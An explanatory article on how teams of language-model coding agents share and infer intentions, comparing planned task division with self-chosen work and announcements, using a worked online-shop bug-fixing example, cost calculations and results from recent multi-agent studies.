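# Sharing and inferring intentions in teams of language-model agents

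## Intentions, duplicated work and contested resources

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model acts repeatedly through tools, seeing the result of each step before it chooses the next. The tools let it read and edit files, run code, search the web or call other software. Asked why a program crashes, an agent can open the source files, try a change, run the tests and use the failures to try again, sometimes for hours, whereas a plain chatbot gives one answer. People now run several agents at once on one goal, hoping to finish sooner than a single agent would. The main measure of speed is the *makespan*, the time until the last agent finishes, and it shrinks only if the agents do different things that fit together.

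A small example illustrates most of what can go wrong. Four coding agents are fixing ten open bugs in an online shop's software. Many parts of the software read the same configuration file, a short list of settings such as how long to wait for the payment service. Nobody has assigned the bugs, so each agent picks one, fixes it and then picks another from the list.

### What each agent sees

*Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual language-model agent as a model with memory, planning and tools built around it. The short-term memory is the context window, the text that the model can take into account at one time. A fact in the prompt is available only during that session unless someone retrains the model, which is expensive.

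Four agents run in four separate sessions, even when they use the same model. If agent A works out that the timeout setting causes the checkout bug, that finding is only in A's context. Agents B, C and D learn of it only if A writes to them or if they happen to read something A has changed.

Coding teams widen this gap on purpose. Each agent usually gets its own working copy of the project (a "worktree" in Git, the version-control system most programmers use), so that one agent's half-finished edits don't break another's tests. B can't see A's edits until the copies are merged. Some teams add a central controller, often another agent, to split up the work and collect the results. The controller sees more than the workers do, but the workers still don't see each other's work.

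### Where parallel work goes wrong

*The Interdisciplinary Study of Coordination* (Malone and Crowston, 1994) defines coordination as "managing dependencies between activities", so independent activities need no coordination. If ten agents each fixed a bug in a different, unrelated program, none of the problems below would arise. The shop's bugs, however, depend on each other in more than one way.

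*Duplicated work* is effort spent on something a teammate has done or is doing, with no gain from the repetition. For example, A and B each spend an hour fixing the login bug, and the team keeps one fix. If a team deliberately sets two agents on one hard bug to keep the better result, the work isn't duplicated in this sense, because the team may gain from the repetition. Malone and Crowston treat assigning tasks as a special case of sharing a scarce resource, the workers' time. So a team could also assign bugs by the methods a workshop might use to share one machine (first come, first served; a priority order; budgets; a manager's decision; bidding).

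A *resource conflict* arises when two agents need the same file, tool, place or budget in ways that cannot both succeed. For example, A restarts the test server while B's tests are running on it. Conflicts are worse when they go unnoticed. Malone and Crowston describe two computer processes that read an account balance at the same moment, each add a deposit and write the result back. One may overwrite the other's value, so that a deposit disappears. Agents that edit a single live copy of the configuration file can overwrite each other's settings in the same way.

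If agents work in separate copies, some of these silent losses show up as conflicts when the copies are merged. A *textual conflict* occurs when two changes affect the same lines and the merge tool cannot combine them automatically. For example, if A sets the payment timeout to 30 seconds and B sets the same line to 60, somebody has to choose one.

A *semantic conflict* occurs when two changes merge cleanly but rest on incompatible assumptions. Suppose A switches the timeout from seconds to milliseconds, changing 30 to 30000 in the configuration file and updating the code that reads it. Meanwhile, B writes a new refund page that reads the same setting as seconds. The changes share no lines and merge cleanly, but the refund page could now wait more than eight hours for the payment service. Malone and Crowston would classify this as a usability problem, since what one activity produces must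 be usable by the activity that receives it.

Research on software merging makes finer distinctions. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) lists textual, syntactic, build and semantic interference. Syntactic interference leaves a program that no longer parses, and build interference leaves one that no longer builds. A compiler will usually catch either within minutes. The refund page, a case of semantic interference, would pass the compiler and any test that doesn't involve a slow payment.

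Textual conflicts are common and easy to count. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) replayed the merges of 747 pairs of concurrent pull requests (proposed sets of changes) written by agents. Pairs from the same kind of agent conflicted 19.8% of the time, and pairs from different kinds conflicted 41.7% of the time. This gap may be due as much to how people deploy mixed agents as to the agents themselves. Most of the files in conflict (84.4%) were ordinary source code, unlike the shared settings file in the shop example. In 42% of the conflicts, the agents' changes clashed over whole files, as when one agent edits a file that another has deleted. The study did not measure build failures or semantic conflicts, so the true rate of incompatible changes is presumably higher.

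Isolation doesn't help with that remainder. Worktrees "isolate bytes", as *Claim Plane* (2026) puts it, without establishing that two planned changes are compatible, and an agent may use much of its budget before the conflict becomes visible. In the study *ParallelPilot* (2026), 11 of 14 participants split up code and tasks so that their parallel agents would not touch each other's output. One participant who had let the work overlap spent longer reconciling the differences than the jobs would have taken one after another.

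### What uncoordinated choice costs

For duplicated work there is a simple calculation. Let *n* agents each pick one of *m* bugs at random, at the same moment and without knowing the others' picks. Consider a single bug. Any one agent passes it over with probability 1 − 1/*m*. The picks are independent, so all *n* agents pass it over with probability (1 − 1/*m*)^*n*, and at least one agent takes it with probability 1 − (1 − 1/*m*)^*n*. Adding this up over all *m* bugs gives the expected number of different bugs that the team takes on:

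$$m\left(1-\left(1-\frac{1}{m}\right)^{n}\right)$$

(The fates of the bugs are not independent of each other, but expected values add up regardless.)

If four agents each pick one of ten bugs at random, without knowing the others' picks, they cover an average of 10 × (1 − 0.9⁴), or about 3.44 bugs. The other 0.56 picks are repeats, so 14% of the team's effort is duplicated on average. The chance that all four picks differ is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or 50.4%, so at least two agents pick the same bug in about half of all rounds.

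| Agents | Open bugs | How they choose | Different bugs covered | Effort wasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | at random | 3.44 | 14% |
| 4 | 4 | at random | 2.73 | 32% |
| 10 | 10 | at random | 6.51 | 35% |
| 4 | 10 | all prefer the same bug | 1 | 75% |

When there are few agents compared with bugs, (*n* − 1)/2*m* is a good enough estimate of the wasted share, which gives 3/20, or 15%, for the shop. The share grows as the list gets shorter, and when only four bugs remain, the same four agents waste about a third of their effort. This matters because the makespan depends on when the last bugs are fixed.

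Assuming that agents choose at random is fairly optimistic, though. Agents reading the same list tend to pick the same bugs, such as an easy one or the one at the top, and copies of one model may well make identical choices. If all four pick the same bug, the team moves at the speed of one agent and costs four times as much. On the other hand, the calculation assumes that every bug takes equally long to fix and that every repeat is a total loss, whereas an agent that notices after ten minutes that another agent is already working on the bug loses only those ten minutes.

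Even if no two agents work on the same bug, they can still conflict over the configuration file. Suppose three of the ten fixes require a change to it, and the four agents take four different bugs at random. Of the 210 possible sets of four bugs, 70 contain at least two of those three, so there is a one in three chance that two or more agents will be changing the shared file at once.

### What a teammate needs to know

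Agent B could have avoided the login bug if it had known that agent A had settled on fixing it. A record of A's finished work would have come too late, and a list of the bugs A would like to see fixed would not have helped B choose, because it would have included all ten.

An *intention* is a future action or subgoal that an agent has settled on, as opposed to one it merely wants or considers. The distinction owes most to the philosopher Michael Bratman. *Two Faces of Intention* (Bratman, 1984) gives the example of someone who knows there isn't time today both to play basketball and to finish a paper. That person can rationally want to do both, but it would be a mistake to intend both. An agent's intentions, unlike its desires, have to fit together into one plan that could succeed if the agent's beliefs are true.

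In the book that followed, Bratman (1987) treats intentions as parts of larger, usually partial plans. A *plan* here is a structure of intentions that the agent has adopted, as distinct from a recipe it merely knows. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, turned this idea into a design for artificial agents. Their example is a person who has decided to attend a meeting. She works out how to get there, ignores options that would make her miss it, and plans the rest of the day on the assumption that she will be there. In their design, a filter that is simple to compute discards options incompatible with existing plans, so the agent does the more demanding work of weighing alternatives only for the few that remain. A second mechanism can override the filter when something important enough comes up. The agent reconsiders constantly if this mechanism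 is too sensitive, and keeps to its plans after the world has changed if it is not sensitive enough.

An agent's intentions filter its options so that it has less to think about, and this works just as well for a teammate. If A intends to fix the login bug, B can take that bug off its own list. B couldn't do this if it knew only that A wanted to fix the bug, because a desire doesn't rule out any options.

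How much an intention rules out depends on how much detail the agent has filled in. In an example from Bratman and his co-authors, a plan to spend all one's cash at lunch clashes with a plan to buy a book with cash, but not with a plan merely to buy the book, since one could pay by card. Likewise, "A will fix the login bug" leaves open whether A will change the configuration file, which A may not know yet.

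*Intention is Choice with Commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) puts Bratman's ideas into formal logic and gives rules for when an agent may drop an intention. Its basic notion is the persistent goal, which an agent has if it believes something is not yet true, wants it to become true, and keeps the goal until it believes the thing has been achieved or never will be. To intend an action is to have a persistent goal of having done it knowingly. *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) restates a version in which the agent may also drop the goal when its reason for it no longer holds. A should therefore give up on the login bug if the bug is already gone, if no fix is possible, or if the shop abolishes logins, but not because it finds another bug more interesting.

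Philosophers still disagree about how much of this is required by rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) describes critics who think there are no special requirements of consistency, only ordinary reasons for doing one thing or another. A team doesn't have to settle this debate, because B can plan around A's intentions only if they are consistent and reasonably stable.

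Bădică and colleagues think it relatively clear that language models have no beliefs or desires in the human sense, but still find the vocabulary useful for structuring what agents do. For coordination, an agent's intentions should be judged by its behaviour. If an agent writes "next I will fix the login bug" into its plan but its later steps don't follow that line, it had no intention that others could rely on.

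Cohen and Levesque use "commitment" for an agent's persistence in pursuing its own goal. Between agents, a *commitment* is an intention that one agent has told others about and that they may rely on until it tells them otherwise.

### Being told and working it out

Agent A can tell agent B its intention through an *announcement*, a message or record in which an agent states its intention before carrying it out. A *claim* is an announcement that also reserves the task or resource, so that other agents must wait, choose something else or be refused. B can also use *goal inference*, which means estimating from observed actions what another agent is trying to achieve. Sometimes B can follow a *convention* without observing anything. A convention is an arbitrary rule, such as "lowest number goes first", that works because everyone follows it.

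For one agent to tell another what it intends, the two need a channel and messages they both understand in the same way, and the sender must settle on a plan early enough for the message to be useful. Writing and reading messages also takes time. Messages are well suited to the shop example, because an agent reading code for the login bug looks the same as one reading code for the checkout bug, and with separate working copies B can't watch A read anyway. A change of units in the configuration file also stays hidden until the merge. Where a collision wastes an hour and a message takes seconds, the agents should send the message.

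Inference can fail even between partners who want to cooperate. Levesque and colleagues imagine two cars in convoy, with the leader showing the way until the follower knows the road home. If the leader makes a turn, the follower may reasonably but wrongly conclude that the leader is lost, and make other plans. If the follower pulls over with engine trouble, the leader may make an equally reasonable mistake, concluding that the follower now knows the way, and drive on. To prevent such mistakes, Levesque and colleagues propose a joint commitment, under which a driver who privately discovers that the goal is achieved or hopeless must let the other know. They assume for simplicity that the drivers can always get the message across.

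Agents often can't tell each other what they intend to do. Agents from different companies may meet in one code repository with no common message format, or with no channel at all. Cooperation between agents that were developed separately, have not practiced together and have no agreement on the particular task is called *zero-shot coordination*. Such agents can only infer each other's intentions or follow a convention. The same is true when the situation changes faster than messages travel, or when a teammate's last announcement is too old to trust. Inference works only if one agent can see the other's actions and those actions differ according to the goal behind them. A convention requires neither, but every agent must apply the same rule to the same list of tasks or resources.

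Agents that can message each other may still need to infer each other's intentions. Suppose A has claimed the login bug and written nothing about the configuration file. Before editing the file, B can ask A and wait for a reply, or it can look at the bug and judge whether a fix is likely to change the file.

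## Choosing between dividing work in advance and letting agents announce it

The designer of the bug-fixing team has to decide whether to use four agents before designing their messages. One agent could fix all ten bugs. A planner (a person, an ordinary program or another agent) could divide the bugs among several agents. Or the agents could choose bugs themselves and announce their choices to one another. Announcements matter most in a team of peers, but agents with a planner still need them, because a fix may require a file that the planner gave to another agent.

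*Building multi-agent systems*, by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, advises starting with one agent. Anthropic found that teams typically use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as one agent for equivalent work. (Tokens are the word fragments in which providers measure and bill what a model reads and writes.) The extra tokens are used to give each agent its own copy of the context, to send messages, and to write summaries at every handover. Some companies Anthropic worked with spent months building elaborate teams, then got equivalent results from one agent with better instructions.

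### What speaks for each option

How much a team can gain depends first on how separable the work is. Amdahl's law, a formula from parallel computing, gives the upper limit. If agents can share out a fraction *p* of the work and the rest has to run alone, *n* agents can be faster than one by at most

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p)+\frac{p}{n}}$$

Suppose the shop's fixes take eight hours of work that agents can split evenly, and preparation and final testing take another two hours, during which agents can't do any other useful work. One agent needs ten hours and four agents need four hours, a speedup of 2.5. Adding more agents could never raise the speedup above 5.

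In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) tested the law on teams of up to five agents, using coding projects with 20 subtasks each. Teams gained most when 18 subtasks were independent and almost nothing when 16 depended on each other. On those serial projects, teams with pre-assigned subtasks were 1.13 times as fast as one agent and used 5.8 times as many tokens.

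The same experiments compared assigning subtasks in advance with letting agents choose their own and message each other about it. With assigned subtasks, the median speedup was 1.36. When agents chose their own, the median was 0.88, which is slower than a single agent, and the median number of failed tests rose from 4 to 19. Agents wrote to the same file at once, replaced each other's files, and started on functions before the code those functions needed existed. Self-selection did let fast agents pick up unfinished work, so teams spent less time waiting for their slowest member. The comparison somewhat favors planning, because the researchers knew every subtask and dependency before the agents started.

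A planner often can't list every task in advance, because new ones appear during the work. Mieczkowski, Ku and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs*, gave teams of five agents a data analysis, a debugging job and a software library to extend. Under a fixed plan, a lead agent set the subtasks and assignments at the start, and nobody could change them. Under an arrangement called LATTE, workers could propose new subtasks as they found them and idle workers could take any that were ready, while the lead kept the shared record consistent. On the library, where the task description listed every function, both arrangements scored 40%. On debugging, the fixed plan scored 44% and LATTE 100%. Peers with no plan also scored 100% on debugging, but they used about three and a half times as many tokens as LATTE.

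The planner also has to predict which files each task will touch. This is easy for a bug report like "The login button is misaligned", which points to one page, but hard for "Customers sometimes pay twice", which could involve almost any file, including the shared configuration file. If the planner guesses wrong, two agents with supposedly separate tasks end up working in the same file, and neither has any reason to check. Tasks whose files are hard to predict favour a single agent, or peers who announce each file when they find they need it.

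Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) gives roughly similar advice. It recommends that most teams start with a lead agent that hands out short, bounded subtasks. Longer-lived teammates that take tasks from a queue suit independent jobs with many steps, and a store that everyone can read and write suits agents that need each other's findings as they work. But details can get lost when every finding passes through the lead, teammates can edit the same file without knowing it, and agents using a shared store may pursue the same clue or keep replying to each other's notes without making progress.

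### Baselines and measures

Results from either arrangement mean little without baselines. A single agent shows how well the model does with nobody to coordinate with. A strict sequence, in which each agent starts from its predecessor's finished work, shows how much quality is lost in the handovers, though it takes longer than parallel work. Parallel agents that send no messages show what happens without coordination. If a team that sends announcements does no better than these silent agents, the announcements waste tokens.

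Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested all of these on pairs of coding tasks in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*. In "contradictory" pairs, both tasks require changes to the same code, and combining two separate solutions fails, although a joint solution exists. In "complementary" pairs, the two pieces of code must fit a shared interface. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 4.8 on 85 pairs, where success means that the final code satisfies both tasks.

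| Set-up | Success, contradictory | Success, complementary | Cost, contradictory / complementary (one agent = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both tasks | 62% | 86% | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| One lead agent delegating both tasks | 58% | 77% | 1.58 / 1.18 |
| One agent after the other | 54% | 77% | 1.18 / 1.12 |
| Two agents in parallel, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% | 1.17 / 1.14 |

On the contradictory pairs, coordination could recover up to 46 percentage points. A lead agent that saw both tasks came close to that, which is good evidence for planning when one planner can see all the tasks. Mediratta and colleagues are interested in cases where no planner can, because separate developers send their agents into the same code without telling anyone.

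A fair comparison gives the single agent the same budget as the team and an equally careful setup. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) tested agents that wrote whole programs from a specification, with and without permission to delegate to parallel helpers ("subagents"). On randomly drawn tasks, subagents raised the share of hidden tests passed by 1 to 5 percentage points and cost 2.6 to 3.8 times as much. At equal cost, one agent did as well or better. Subagents helped more on hard programs, adding 8.8 points with the model GPT-5.6 Sol, but they raised the cost by 275%. Adding one sentence that told a lone agent to probe the original program before rebuilding it gained 6.7 points and raised the cost by only 50%, so much of the apparent benefit of teamwork came from more checking.

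Builders also need to run each set-up more than once, because two runs of the same set-up on the same task differed by about 7 points on average in that study, more than the average gain from subagents. *When Agents Coordinate* (2026) reports a scaling exponent that changed from 1.76 to 2.44 between sessions of one task with the same model.

Success on the task doesn't show why a team did well or badly, so a builder should also record the following:

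- **Duplication:** the share of effort that the team wasted on repeats. For the LATTE experiments, Mieczkowski and colleagues counted the characters that agents wrote but that never reached the final product: about 5,000 per run with LATTE and 78,000 among peers with no plan.
- **Conflicts:** both textual and semantic, which means testing the merged code as well as merging it. In 58% of the failures on contradictory pairs that Mediratta and colleagues examined in parallel set-ups, each agent's change passed its own tests and no combination of the two changes worked.
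- **Share of changes merged:** how many of the proposed changes ended up in the product.
- **Makespan:** including the time for merging and repairs.
- **Tokens:** the total over all agents, weighted by price.

A team can score well on almost any one of these measures by doing worse on another. For example, agents that take turns never conflict, but their makespan is as long as a single agent's.

### When announcements pay for themselves

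A model rereads its whole context at every step. Providers cache recently read text and charge less for rereading it, so raw token counts overstate the cost. Mediratta and colleagues count a reread token as 0.1 freshly read tokens and a written token as 5. The prices in Lyu and colleagues' study have the same ratios: $4 per million tokens freshly read, $0.40 per million reread and $20 per million written.

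Suppose fixing one bug uses 200,000 tokens on this scale, or 80 cents. Four agents picking at random from ten bugs duplicate an average of 0.56 fixes per round, which wastes about 112,000 tokens.

Now let each agent post one announcement of 100 tokens and then take 50 more steps to finish its bug. Writing the announcement costs 500. The three teammates read it for the first time, which costs 300. After that it sits in all four contexts, and each agent rereads it 50 times. That makes 20,000 reread tokens, which cost 2,000. One announcement therefore costs 2,800 tokens, and all four cost 11,200. In general, *n* agents that each post *a* tokens and then take *k* steps pay

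$$n\,a\,\bigl(5+(n-1)+0.1\,n\,k\bigr)$$

In this example, announcements save as many tokens as they use if they prevent one in ten duplicated tasks. Without a cache, they would use 83,200 tokens, about three quarters of the tokens wasted on duplicated work, and the case for announcing would be much weaker.

Checking for messages can easily cost more than the messages themselves. If checking the message board takes a separate step, and the agent's context holds 40,000 tokens, each check costs 4,000 even when nothing is new. The remaining saving of about 100,000 tokens would be used up by 25 checks, or about six per agent. Four agents that checked after every step would use 800,000, seven times the cost of the duplicated work. It's much cheaper to have the program that runs the agents insert new messages into their contexts as part of the next ordinary step.

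Announcements are also less useful when the task list is long. With 100 open bugs, agents picking at random rarely choose the same one, so the expected waste falls to about 12,000 tokens and the announcements save roughly as many tokens as they use. Team size matters less, because both the duplicated work and the rereading grow roughly with the square of the number of agents.

A planner's assignments use even fewer tokens, because each agent needs to read only its own. Four assignments of 100 tokens use about 4,400 tokens on the same assumptions. Most of the tokens go to the reading the planner must do to work out which fixes touch which files, and in unfamiliar code that could take more tokens than all the announcements together.

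These figures leave out conflicts over the configuration file, which announcements may also prevent. They assume that agents choose at random, but similar agents often don't. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time gave their working branch the same name, "mvp-game-loop".

### Swarms with a forum

That observation comes from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026), which also contains the most striking result in favour of letting agents organise themselves. Anthropic gave 45 agents a virtual machine each, a shared forum and identical instructions to find security vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. The agents reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which were new and valid. For comparison, Anthropic also ran independent agents without a forum, assigning each a part of the code to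 search in advance.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the swarm found 266 vulnerabilities using 27 million tokens, or about 100,000 per vulnerability. The pre-assigned agents found 21 using 6.5 million, or about 310,000 per vulnerability. However, Anthropic had told the pre-assigned agents to look only in each project's core directories, and roughly half of the vulnerabilities the swarm found were elsewhere. If we count only the 133 or so in core directories, the swarm used about 200,000 tokens per vulnerability, and Anthropic describes the two methods as comparable. Most of the swarm's apparent advantage may therefore come from the freedom to search where vulnerabilities were easiest to find, which a planner could also have allowed.

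The experiment had no baseline of 45 agents with the same freedom and budget but no forum, so it is unclear how much the forum helped. It probably did help, since agents built tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. The two methods found only 12 vulnerabilities in common, so the swarm missed 9 of the 21 that the pre-assigned agents found. For a search like this, it may be best to run both.

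An agent that misses a vulnerability doesn't break another agent's work. Anthropic also tried a job with more dependencies, in which swarms of 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a browser-based text fantasy game. The agents again had a forum, along with a shared repository. All of the games were bad, so the interesting results are about how the agents worked together.

Anthropic measured the share of pull requests that the swarm merged, and "code sharing", which is roughly how much of the files an agent worked on came from other agents. Swarms of 80 agents running the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests, respectively, but merged few of them, often because the changes conflicted and the agents gave up on them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but the typical agent did little work on files that other agents had written. Only Sonnet 5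 combined a high merge rate with a fair amount of sharing.

Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview had mostly learned to work in separate files, which would look like coordination to a builder who checked only conflicts or merged changes. That's fine for the shop's bugs, and a planner would try to arrange the same thing. It's less clear that agents working this way can produce a coherent game, because the combat system has to fit the map and the inventory.

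Anthropic tried giving the swarm instructions that set roles or named one agent as chief executive, but neither made much difference. *When Agents Coordinate* reports that teams of eight agents with a coordinator named in the prompt did no better than flat teams, whatever the rules for sharing files. A planner seems to help by dividing the work well, and naming an agent as coordinator doesn't make it do that.

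### How a planner can draw the boundaries

Yang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *When Parallelism Pays Off*, treat the division as an optimisation problem. Their system, Co-Coder, writes a whole software project from its requirements. It looks for the division *P* of the files among agents that minimises

$$T(P) = W(P) + \alpha\, C(P)$$

Here *W* is the time the work takes, measured as the longest chain of files that agents have to write one after another. *C* measures communication by adding up the dependencies between files assigned to different agents, each weighted by how much the two files share, and *α* sets how heavily *C* counts.

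A small example shows the trade-off. A settings file takes 10 minutes to write, and a checkout page and a refund page take 20 minutes each. Both pages depend on the settings, and passing the details to another agent takes 5 minutes per page. One agent needs 50 minutes. Three agents need 40, with 30 for writing the settings and then a page, and 10 for two transfers. Two agents need 35 if one writes both the settings and the checkout page, because that leaves only one transfer. If a transfer takes 25 minutes, two agents need 55, so a single agent is fastest.

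Real projects have too many possible divisions to try them all, so Co-Coder uses a series of shortcuts:

1. A language model reads the requirements and writes a blueprint that lists, for each planned file, the functions and classes it will define and the files it will use.
2. Co-Coder turns the blueprint into a graph, with an arrow for each dependency. An arrow weighs more if one file uses things that the other defines.
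3. It takes out the hubs. A file that more than 40% of the others depend on gets a group to itself, so that it doesn't hold up any other group's chain. Files that themselves depend on more than 40% of the others go into one group for final integration.
4. It clusters the remaining files with an algorithm called Infomap, which imagines a walker following the arrows at random, more often along heavy ones. Files among which the walker lingers form a group.
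5. It looks inside each group for files that could run side by side. A file moves out to a group of its own if nothing else in its group depends on it and it shares its only prerequisite there with another file.
6. Each file becomes available as soon as its prerequisites are finished, and the agent that owns its group writes it. At the end, a lead agent runs the tests and sends each failure to the group that owns the file.

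In the shop, the configuration file would be a hub, and one agent would finish it before the others needed it.

Yang and colleagues tested Co-Coder on 28 Python projects with the small model GPT-5-mini. On the 18 larger projects, it passed 34.1% of the tests on average, compared with 20.1% for a single agent. It also took 1,315 seconds instead of 2,756 and cost 35% less. Giving every file its own agent passed 23.3% and cost 60% more than the single agent. Claude Code's agent teams, in which a lead starts other sessions that message each other, were fastest at 680 seconds but passed only 16.3%. Co-Coder's advantage tended to be larger in projects with more dependencies per file, which suggests that the grouping is what helps.

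The gains depend on an accurate blueprint of the files, which is easier to get when agents write a project from scratch than when they fix obscure bugs in an old one. When almost every file depends on almost every other, Co-Coder puts them all into one group and the work becomes sequential. The results of Lyu and colleagues suggest that a stronger model might also manage the whole project alone.

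*Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (Muku, 2026) describes a planner that divides changes to existing code among agents. Each task lists the files it will write and the interfaces it relies on. If two tasks would write the same file, the first task on the list owns it, and the planner tells the other agent to leave that file alone and put its work elsewhere. The planner draws an arrow from each task that changes an interface to each task that uses it, and orders the merges so that the changes land first. Agents that rely on a changing interface receive its exact new form. The planner then goes through the tasks in merge order and puts each into the earliest batch in which no other task writes the same files.

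In the shop example, where A and B clashed over the timeout's units, the planner would, before B started, tell it to expect milliseconds, and would merge A's change first.

Muku's test suite, NP-Bench, includes a nearly identical case. One agent renames an invoice field and changes its unit from dollars to cents while another writes code that adds up invoices. The changes merge cleanly, but the total is wrong unless the second agent adapts. With Claude Opus 4.8, the merged code worked in 0 of 15 runs without coordination, 0 of 15 when the second agent got a vague warning that a teammate might be editing something, and 15 of 15 with the plan. The much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in 3 of 5 runs with the plan. In a separate test, none of five agents touched a file that the planner had told it to leave alone.

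The comparison favors the planned agents, because only they learned the new field's name and unit, and the others had no way of finding out. An ordinary message with the same content, sent early enough, might have worked just as well. Muku acknowledges that the test doesn't separate the effect of early timing from that of exact information. Muku also used file lists written by hand for each task, so its results show that agents follow and use a good plan, but the harder problem of predicting the files remains open.

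Without a dependency graph, the planner has to define the boundaries between tasks in words, and vague wording leads to duplicated work. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that splits a question among subagents, which search the web in parallel. In early versions, the lead agent gave short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent looked into the 2021 car industry chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

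Anthropic changed its instructions so that the lead agent gave each subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits to its task. Anthropic also set rules for team size, because early versions sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple question. Under these rules, finding a simple fact took one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls, a comparison took two to four subagents, and only complex research took more than ten. On Anthropic's internal test, a team led by Claude Opus 4 with Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2%, although multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat.

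The instructions had to be right the first time, because the lead agent waited for a whole set of subagents to finish and couldn't redirect them while they worked. The subagents also couldn't coordinate with each other, even if two of them began to overlap halfway through.

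## Writing an announcement that another agent can act on

Unlike the subagents in Anthropic's research system, many agents can write to each other, but this helps only if their messages are clear. The designer has to decide what an announcement contains, how detailed it is, who receives it, and where it is kept afterwards. For each choice, it helps to ask what the receiver can rule out after reading the announcement.

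### A poor and a good announcement

In the shop, agent A has chosen the checkout bug and thinks the payment timeout is to blame. It could post this:

> Looking into the payment problems. Might need to change some settings.

Or it could post this:

> I am fixing only bug 4, "Checkout fails on slow connections". I will change checkout.py, payment_client.py and the payment_timeout line of the configuration file. I will read orders.py without changing it. My change switches payment_timeout from seconds to milliseconds, so 30 becomes 30000, and any code that reads it must expect milliseconds. I should have a pull request open within 50 steps. If the fault is on the payment company's side, I will stop and post here.

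Agent B is about to pick a bug, and the refund page is one of its options.

| What B has to decide | After the poor announcement | After the good one |
|---|---|---|
| Which bugs to leave alone | Perhaps checkout, refunds and double payments, perhaps none | Bug 4 |
| Whether to edit the configuration file | No way to tell | Yes, except for one line |
| How the refund page should read the timeout | In seconds, as the file now has it, which will be wrong | In milliseconds |
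| When A's change will be ready to build on | No way to tell | After about 50 steps |

"Looking into" and "might" describe what A is considering, and Bratman's distinction implies that B can't plan around that. If B is cautious, it avoids every payment bug and the team loses some of its parallel work; otherwise, it may start on the same bug as A.

The poor announcement is about 15 tokens long and the good one about 130. Under the earlier cost assumptions (four agents that each take 50 more steps), an announcement costs the team 28 times its length because every agent keeps rereading it. The good announcement therefore costs about 3,200 tokens more, less than 2% of a 200,000-token bug fix.

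### The parts and how much detail they need

The *subgoal* should match an item on the agents' shared list and give the item's number if it has one. "Payment problems" fails because the list has no such item.

*Resources* need two lists, one of files the agent will read and one of files it will change, because other agents may need to respond differently to each. If agents A and B both only read orders.py, neither has to adjust its plan. If both want to change it, one of them should wait, or they should divide the file. If A changes a file that B reads, they can work at the same time, provided B knows what the file will contain after the change.

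B learns that from A's *interface decisions*. An interface is whatever one piece of code relies on in another, such as a function's name, the order of its inputs or the unit of a setting. The announcement has to state these decisions exactly, because in Muku's invoice test a vague warning was no better than no warning.

The *expected finish* lets B choose between waiting for A and taking another bug first. Steps or events ("when the pull request is open") work better than minutes, since an agent can count its steps but may have no clock. If the 50 steps pass without news, B also has a reason to ask A for an update.

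Finally, the *condition for giving up* is the discovery that would make A drop the bug. B can't see when A concludes that the bug is already fixed or can't be fixed, so it helps B to know in advance what A is unsure about. If B has evidence that the payment company's service is down, it can tell A at once.

More detail lets the reader rule out more possibilities, but only up to a point. If all four agents posted their full working plans, at 1,000 tokens each, the plans would use about 112,000 tokens on the same assumptions, as much as the agents waste when they pick bugs at random. Long plans also go out of date sooner, since any step may change after the next test run. An announcement should cover whatever other agents could collide with or build on, which excludes details such as the order in which A will run its tests.

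A usually can't fill in every part of the announcement at the start, because it doesn't yet know which files the fix will touch. If it waits until it knows, B may pick the same bug in the meantime. A can avoid this by posting the subgoal as soon as it has chosen it, then posting the files and interface decisions before its first edit. In tests of agents that message each other freely, early and specific plans are associated with fewer conflicts. Even a perfect announcement doesn't stop B from editing the timeout line, so the team also needs a claim, which reserves the line for A.

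### Who should receive it

The simplest rule is for every agent to broadcast its announcements to all the others. Each of *n* agents then sends *n* − 1 messages a round, for a total of *n*(*n* − 1), which is 12 for four agents, 90 for ten and 6,320 for eighty.

The 12 deliveries among the shop's four agents use few tokens. A team of eighty agents with 200 bugs would have the same number of bugs per agent as the shop. If its agents picked bugs at random, they would waste about 17% of their effort on duplicates. If they broadcast 100-token announcements instead, each agent would spend about 48,400 tokens writing, reading and rereading them. That is 24% of the tokens a fix takes, which is more than the duplicates would waste.

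Agents could instead send each announcement only to the teammates it concerns, but the sender may leave out one that needed it. In a team of four, if each agent writes to one teammate instead of three, there are 8 fewer deliveries, which saves 4,800 tokens at about 600 tokens each. One duplicated fix uses 200,000 tokens, so selective sending uses more tokens overall if it raises the chance of a duplicate by more than 2.4 percentage points. A small team should therefore broadcast. In a team of eighty, if each agent wrote to only five others, the team would save about 3.5 million tokens a round, about as many as 18 duplicated fixes use, so it could tolerate some mistakes.

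Ding, Huang and Lu (2020) used reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and error from rewards, to train agents to decide whom to write to. They argue that broadcasting gives agents redundant information that can impair learning. During training, their method estimates how good each combination of the agents' actions is, and uses this to calculate how strongly one agent influences another. Where the influence is strong, it labels communication between the two as necessary. A small network then learns to predict these labels from what a single agent can observe. In the shop, this network could miss that A needs to write to B, because nothing A observes in its own working copy shows that B has started a refund page.

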